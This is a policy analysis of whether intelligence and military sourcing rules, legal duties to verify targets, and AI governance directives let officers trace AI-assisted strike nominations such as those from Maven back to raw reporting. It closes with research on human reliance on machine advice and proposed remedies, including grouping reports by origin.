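The directive applies to the intelligence community as the National Security Act defines it. The Act lists agencies such as the CIA and the DIA, along with the intelligence branches of the armed services, but not the combatant commands, where staff assemble many nominations. The president, or the director of national intelligence together with the defence secretary, can add other organisations. A command's folder may contain a DIA assessment with full endnotes, but the directive does not require endnotes for the conclusion the command draws from it.

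The database entry is harder to classify. I think "IRGC facility" conveys an analytic assessment and doesn't merely record a fact, because an analyst must infer a building's use from pictures and reports. Still, a rule that requires superscript numbers and endnotes was clearly written for documents, and a one-line label has nowhere to put them.

An intelligence agency may also issue software output, such as the imagery agency's computer-vision detections, after testing the model but without anyone checking each detection. The directive doesn't settle whether that testing counts as reviewing or validating the product. An analyst who uses such a detection in a covered assessment must cite it in an endnote, because a "source" can be a data record, but the detection itself might need no sourcing.

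ODNI's Directive 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), uses broader language and directs agencies to use proper sourcing under Directive 206 in "all analytic products". Since it refers back to 206, it probably carries over the same limits. An agency could cite it to support sourcing its target folders, but it would be weak grounds for compelling an unwilling agency to do so.

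On the most natural reading, the rules depend on who wrote an item and whether an agency listed it, regardless of how it is used. A label that puts a building on a strike list may therefore be exempt from the full sourcing required of a study that nobody acts on.

### The military's own rules

The Joint Chiefs' 2016 target development standards apply to combatant commands. Staff could write a source summary in the open section of the target folder, but the standards don't set requirements for one as detailed as Directive 206's.

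*Joint Publication 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs' targeting manual, has stricter requirements for keeping intelligence current than for explaining where it came from. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, the manual's appendix on target development requires staff to confirm that a target is a lawful military objective, keep target data current, and review intelligence of every kind rather than accept an old database label unchecked. A staff could do all of this and still send the commander a conclusion that doesn't show which source it depends on.

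Only the 2018 edition of the manual is public. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says that the Pentagon updated the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026 but released neither version. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the April text, which is unclassified. It has new material on reducing civilian harm, but their account doesn't mention sourcing.

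As of 2026, doctrine still makes vetting optional, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Vetting is the main point at which agencies bound by Directives 203 and 206 formally judge a command's nomination. If the commander skips it, none of those agencies has to look at the finished file.

Making vetting compulsory would require enough people to do it, as well as a rule. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

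### The legal duty to verify a target

A commander may skip vetting a target but must still verify it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that its target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats this duty as customary law, which binds all states. Under Article 52, an attacker must presume that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not serving the military if there is doubt.

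Neither article mentions sources, and neither sets a probability at which doubt ends. What is feasible depends on time, resources and circumstances. If a truck is about to fire a rocket, staff may only have time to look at the latest video. If a building has been in a database for years, they can ask how old the label is and whether the supporting reports are independent. It's hard to see how they could do everything feasible to verify the target without asking those questions.

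Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences of a strike based on wrong information. Just Security considers the duty to attack only military targets objective, so a strike directed at a school violates it even if everyone involved believed the building was a base. It treats failure to check as a separate violation, and says that using years-old data on a fixed, observable site is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify.

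The United States considers it enough for a commander to have a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, since commanders can act only on the information they have. The dispute is then over what counts as reasonable. A commander cannot redo his staff's analysis, so relying on it is normally reasonable. That reliance is harder to defend if the system showed him an alert that the record was old, or if he never asked what the conclusion was based on.

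In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets, but that a small number of failures does not prove the system inadequate. It advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because another agency had given them wrong information. The same reasoning would help a commander who relied on a DIA label. It would help less if the system itself were at fault, for example if an analyst's note never reached the target database.

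A UN mission cited grounds to believe that Minab was a war crime. Just Security argues that the crime requires intent and knowledge, and that a mistake based on stale records falls well short. It considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because that requires only a duty the accused knew or should have known about, and a culpable failure to perform it. On that view, a written sourcing rule for target files would make the duty easier to prove, which would give the people who have to sign the files a reason to oppose the rule.

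### Rules on artificial intelligence

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued on 17 January as Directive 505, comes closest to a source-attribution rule for software. Intelligence agencies must keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". When relevant, they must design AI so that their staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206. They must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless operations, security or the protection of sources prevent it. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the system's recommendations.

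These requirements would help the officer reviewing the compound, but like Directive 206, they bind intelligence agencies. They would apply to DIA analysts using Maven for intelligence work but apparently not to a combatant command's own staff using the same software. The directive that sets them also requires agencies to track AI "provenance", but there the word means the model's history, which goes into a central registry, so an officer could learn which model scored the compound without learning which reports it used.

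ODNI's standard 206-01, of December 2024, covers citing AI. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT ICD 206-01* explains that the standard, unlike Directives 203 and 206, tells analysts how to document their use of an AI tool. But the standard covers public and commercially available information, and MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* describes it as a standard for analytic products. A score that a command calculates from intercepts fits neither description.

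Directive 505's framework for managing risk incorporates the banned uses and minimum practices in President Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and its accompanying document. In June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which removed the basis for that part of the directive. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old policy outdated and a burden on AI adoption. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum offers no comparable framework to protect rights.

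The clauses on traceability and sourcing don't depend on the old memorandum, so they should survive. Federal law also requires AI policies for the intelligence agencies, which PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* summarises as covering audit documentation, tracking linked systems when a model changes, and records of synthetic training data. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the new memorandum orders further policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could eventually fill some of the gap.

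The Pentagon's best-known AI rule, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* reports that the June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

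Software that only proposes targets for a person to approve probably falls outside the directive, because the missile is the weapon and the software doesn't fire it. But the boundary is disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a critical gap in the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. An officer can also satisfy the rule on human judgement by deciding to strike on the basis of an unexplained score of 0.94, without knowing the sources behind it.

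The revised targeting doctrine could give software a larger role. According to the Bloomberg report on NDTV, the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" instead of people initiating them. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

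Rules for buying software could require a record of sources before a system reaches any command. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested the Pentagon's main route for buying software by following two hypothetical programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the planning stage. At each step they checked whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support. They found weak or absent direction on training data, tracing models and when to retrain them. Controls for human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents, leaving each programme office to interpret them.

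The study's list of 20 governing documents, as of November 2025, includes one on human factors and two on responsible AI. None is titled or described as a document on human oversight of AI, and Directive 3000.09 is not on the list. The study examined written policy, so a well-run office might still build good controls. It also deals more with the origin of training data than with the reports behind a particular nomination.

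### Applying Directive 206 to a fused score

Extending the directive to a score would first require deciding which authority to use. An intelligence agency could list its own scores as covered products. For a command's nominations, it would be simpler for the Joint Chiefs to write equivalent requirements into the target development standards.

The software would then have to identify which reports deserve a citation. A model may have thousands of features, and Directive 206 warns against exhaustive source lists. One workable test is to remove each report in turn and recalculate the probability. The original calculation treats all four reports as independent. In that calculation, removing the intercept lowers the compound's probability from 0.94 to 0.73, while removing the model score lowers it only to 0.89. If the neighbour and the model both depended on the call, the software should remove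 all three together, leaving only the image detection. The probability is then 0.25 if the picture is new (a likelihood ratio of 3) and 0.22 if it is seven years old (a ratio of 2.6). A source summary would need this combined result, which the software can calculate only if it has a record of each report's origin.

The system would also have to save what it used. When a source can change or disappear, Directive 206 requires the agency to keep a record for at least a year. For a score, the record would include the input values, the weights, the model version and the date of each underlying event. A one-year minimum is too short for buildings that stay in target databases for decades.

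The strongest objection is that sourcing would slow targeting. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, the directive lets an agency issue a product first and add the sourcing within 30 days. That works for a written assessment but not for a strike. At the average rate of about 340 targets a day in the 2026 war, US forces would have struck about 10,000 targets before the sourcing for the first was due. Speed is less of a problem for fixed sites, because staff can write their summaries in peacetime and only need to check them for changes before an attack.

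More staff could solve part of the volume problem. If a summary took 15 minutes to write, 1,000 targets would need 250 hours, or 25 people working ten hours each. The approving officer's workload would be harder to reduce, since spending two minutes reading about each of 340 targets a day takes more than 11 hours. Under that pressure, staff might also paste in standard sentences. Most of the fully graded reports in the 1968 Army exercise got the same Admiralty code grade, so staff can fill in a compulsory box without adding much information.

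Protecting sources is only a partial obstacle, because a summary can describe how reports are related without naming anyone. Directive 206 lets analysts leave details out of an endnote if a reader with the right access can still find the source. Directive 208 provides for versions at a lower classification. The officer could learn what he needs from a line such as "One human source, who did not get his information from the intercept." But whoever writes that line has to see both files, and even a hint that an intercept exists can endanger the collection. An allied service may also refuse to explain how its informant knew. The summary should then record the refusal, so the officer knows that nobody has established whether the two reports are independent.

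## Can an approving officer trace a nomination to raw reporting?

The intelligence agencies' sourcing rules probably don't bind a command's own staff, so what an officer can learn about the compound depends on what the software records and shows him. A full trace would give him:

- a list of the sources, with a link to each document;
- the ancestry of each source, back to an observation that has no earlier source;
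- the result of the calculation with a source removed.

A system can provide the list without being able to provide the ancestry or the removal.

### What a list of sources leaves out

Suppose the officer opens all four entries on the compound's list and every link works. In the human report, the neighbour calls the compound a headquarters, but the report omits that he heard this from the man on the telephone, because the allied service removed that detail. The officer can't recover it from the links, which lead only to origins that somebody recorded. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), on detecting sources that copy one another, points out that tools for managing the lineage of data assume that users or applications have already supplied that lineage.

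The officer could instead try removing reports. The table shows the probability that the compound is a command post after each removal, with a new picture. The last column counts only the strongest remaining report from each origin.

| Removed | Reports treated as independent | Reports grouped by origin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Model score | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Image detection | 0.84 | 0.40 |
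| Human report | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Intercept | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Intercept, human report and model score | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the caller was boasting, or was not at the compound, the intercept, the human report and the model score all fail together, which leaves 0.25. An officer who saw only the single removals in the middle column would miss this and think the case was robust, because the worst of them still leaves 0.73.

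The 0.57 in the last column is the estimate based on the neighbour's account without the intercepted call. An officer deciding on a strike is more likely to need the 0.25, because he wants to know the estimate if the caller is wrong.

Removing any three of the four reports leaves a probability of 0.40 or less, so the officer has to know which three belong together. Trying every combination doesn't solve the problem, because a file with 20 reports has 1,140 possible groups of three.

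Two reports with separate recorded origins may also have a common cause, such as an enemy's deception plan. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026), a paper on robots that work alongside people, proposes a way to stop a system from counting one origin several times, but it cautions that its groupings "do not certify statistical independence".

### What approvers are known to see

In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands poised to scale targeting capabilities via Palantir’s Maven system*, from May 2024, Palantir executive Andrew Locke described how a nomination leaves the Maven Smart System's detection screen. He said the software takes "all the metadata associated with those detections" and packages it in the format staff already use. The nomination then appears on a board. The metadata might include the sensor, time and position of each detection, but Locke didn't specify.

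He also said users check that what the AI suggested is actually there. That check can confirm that a truck or an antenna is present, but the compound's nomination depends on what the building is used for.

The Pentagon's public demonstrations deal mostly with the strike. According to CSIS, a user selects a detected target, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects. CSIS doesn't mention a display of how old the evidence is or where it came from. Rozouvan reports that in trials a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet, which leaves little room for supporting documents.

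Accounts also conflict on how much an approver depends on a language model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says Claude helps coordinate Maven's other components and does not directly recommend targets. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war.

| Part of the trace | On the public record | Undisclosed |
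|---|---|---|
| Source list | The target database holds serial numbers of source documents, and Maven nominations include detection metadata | Which metadata the approver sees, whether he can open the raw reporting from his screen, and whether his clearance allows it |
| Ancestry | No description of such a feature | Whether Maven records what each item came from or warns of a shared origin |
| Removal | No description of such a feature | Whether anyone can recalculate a result without a source |

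The organisations responsible for Maven have been "largely tight-lipped" about it since 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The gaps in the table therefore don't show that the features are missing.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a design for Brazil's armed forces, would require every recommendation to be traceable to the sources consulted. It would score a system by the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence. A system could score well on that measure even if each chain ended at a document like the neighbour's report. Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype.

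### The case for a single interface

Officers could not trace nominations well through separate systems either. Before Maven, analysts might compare printouts from terminals in different places, according to CSIS, and much of the material never reached an analyst. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Without software to pick out the useful images, an officer could not have traced a nomination to most of them.

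A single interface clearly improves the source list. An analyst who doubts the intercept can open a picture of the same compound without switching systems, and may notice a playground. It could also make the rest of the trace easier, since software can log which items a score used and repeat the calculation in moments. Staff working from printouts would have had to do both by hand.

But putting the sources on one screen does not record what each was derived from. The compound's four reports would appear side by side on the map and look like four separate signs of a headquarters. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but does not measure whether users can tell which sources are independent.

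### Whether people use source information

Even a good source list helps only if somebody opens the documents. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, cites earlier work in which only 10–28% of people clicked the links an AI system gave them, and about 7% did for health information. When the researchers placed the evidence beside the claim, people said they used it, whether or not the system explained its answer. The researchers suggest that reading it there took less effort than following a link, though people may also have taken fact-checking more seriously.

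Citations can affect readers who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, and trusted them less when they checked the citations. Checking may have exposed poor answers, or distrustful people may have checked more often.

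Information about where reports originated is harder to use. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read one article predicting growth and one predicting the opposite. The other two groups read four articles predicting growth and one predicting the opposite. In one of these groups, the four articles each cited a different expert, and in the other they all cited the same one.

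Citing four experts raised participants' confidence in growth by 15 points out of 100 compared with the first group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The difference was not statistically significant, although participants remembered the sources well. In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable, but even their ratings showed no significant difference.

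People were better at discounting repetition when the articles described an eyewitness event. In articles about a bear on a school campus, four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one witness quoted four times raised it by only 4. An officer might therefore discount repeated accounts of a truck in the yard but fail to discount repeated claims that the compound is a headquarters, which has to be inferred.

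Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, tested how obvious a shared source must be before people discount it. Participants rated 12 claims before and after reading four social media posts about each. In the first two experiments, with 111 and 109 people, it made no difference whether the posts had one source or four. People discounted the shared source only in the third experiment, where the posts made clear that their writers had relied on it.

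The number of reports matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed 132 people up to ten posts supporting a claim about genetically modified crops, citing either the same expert or different ones. Confidence rose similarly in both groups over the first four posts. After that, only new experts raised it further. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts opposing the crops, gave a similar result. The compound's file has four reports, which is within the range where repeating one expert raised confidence about as much as adding new ones.

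Difficulty with the arithmetic may explain some of this. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to form estimates from overlapping signals. On a scale where 0 means allowing correctly for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median was 0.68 among 47 people. It was 0.65 in a version with higher stakes, where average earnings were about €19 instead of €10. In a simpler version of the task the median was 0.00, although individual answers varied widely. These results are a reason to let software do the calculation rather than urge officers to be careful.

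None of these participants were approving officers, and trained staff may do better.

### Reliance on machine advice

The closest evidence on military users comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022.

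Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers analysed the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could see the correct answer without help.

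| Outcome, as a share of those rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These shares include rounds with both right and wrong advice. The researchers estimate that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong advice, compared with 18.2% for the public. Their model adjusts for several differences, including scores in a practice round, where the cadets did much better. The researchers suggest that military and AI training helped, but the study cannot establish that.

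The second row is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with the person's first answer, although the researchers describe it as people rejecting advice that contradicted them. The public's total of 1,592 rounds is almost exactly what 702 people would produce in five easier rounds if 45% of them had AI advice. If rounds with matching advice are included, people who kept a correct answer would be counted as refusing correct advice, and the true refusal rate could be much lower.

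People can also die when operators dismiss correct information from a system. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's identification of it as civilian.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%, against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. This suggests officers would pay attention to a statement of how well a score has been tested.

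The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gives no warning. Some staff reportedly made this kind of error before the Minab strike. The cadets could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft, whereas an officer given a score of 0.94 cannot tell from a picture whether a building is used as a command post.

### Remedies at approval

Grouping reports by origin shows the officer which ones share a source. The intercept, human report and model score would appear under "man on the telephone", and the image detection under "satellite picture". The experiment by Alister and colleagues suggests that a heading may not be enough, so the display should also state how the reports are connected, such as "the neighbour heard this from the caller". It should also mark any report whose origin nobody knows.

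Software could then show the probability without the strongest origin, which is the one whose removal lowers it most. For the compound, the line would read "0.67, or 0.25 without the man on the telephone". It would take seconds to read and spare the officer the arithmetic that participants found difficult. But if the software has no record of ancestry, the line would read "0.94, or 0.73 without the intercept", and the officer would be better off without the line.

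A target with a low second figure may still be right, because one excellent source may be enough. The officer can use the low figure to see what to verify, in this case who the caller was and where he was speaking from. A rule that rejected every nomination scoring below 0.50 without its strongest origin would discard many real command posts.

Showing conflicts and dates beside the score improves the list, but it doesn't show which reports the score came from or provide a way to remove one. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) offers some support for showing this information, based on two online experiments with a data-analysis chatbot. Links to the steps behind a claim tended to raise people's ratings of correct claims. When the display also highlighted inconsistencies, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate. The experiments measured perceptions,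 not decisions. In the Minab case, commanders reportedly saw warnings about old records and set them aside, so showing a date doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

A reviewer told to argue against the nomination can ask for every part of the trace but does not supply any of it. The Air Force inspector general proposed such a role after the Kabul strike. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against over-reliance prompt people to think critically and verify the output independently. That finding supports appointing such a reviewer only indirectly, because it concerns system design rather than an appointed critic.

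The reviewer needs the ancestry as much as the officer does, because he can't tell from the source list alone which reports would be wrong together. He is also the natural person to order a new picture or search public records. Reviewing 340 targets a day at ten minutes each would take about six people working ten hours each.

### What approval comes too late to recover

Staff can recover some lost information if the system saved its inputs. Software can then recalculate the conflict between sources or repeat the fusion without one sensor, and a different analyst can review the stored footage. These checks take time, and somebody has to request them.

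Other information, such as the 2019 note about the Minab school, is outside the file, so the officer or a reviewer would have to search for it.

Nobody can recover information that was never recorded or no longer exists, such as a finding that staff never wrote up, the doubts behind a grade of C given without a note, or an event date that the database did not keep.

Of these losses, how a source knew something is probably the most important. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes Horizon, an experimental program for combining evidence about a target's identity. Its designers did not expect dependence to be a serious concern for most sources, but they made an exception for intelligence reports, whose independence is often hard to judge when nobody knows what they are based on. Horizon could allow for possible dependence when combining reports, but somebody had to suspect it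 first.

No display can show how the neighbour knew about the headquarters if nobody asked him. Someone would have to go back and ask, or persuade the allied service to do so, which could take days. A force often has that much time when the target is a building, but rarely when it is chasing a truck.
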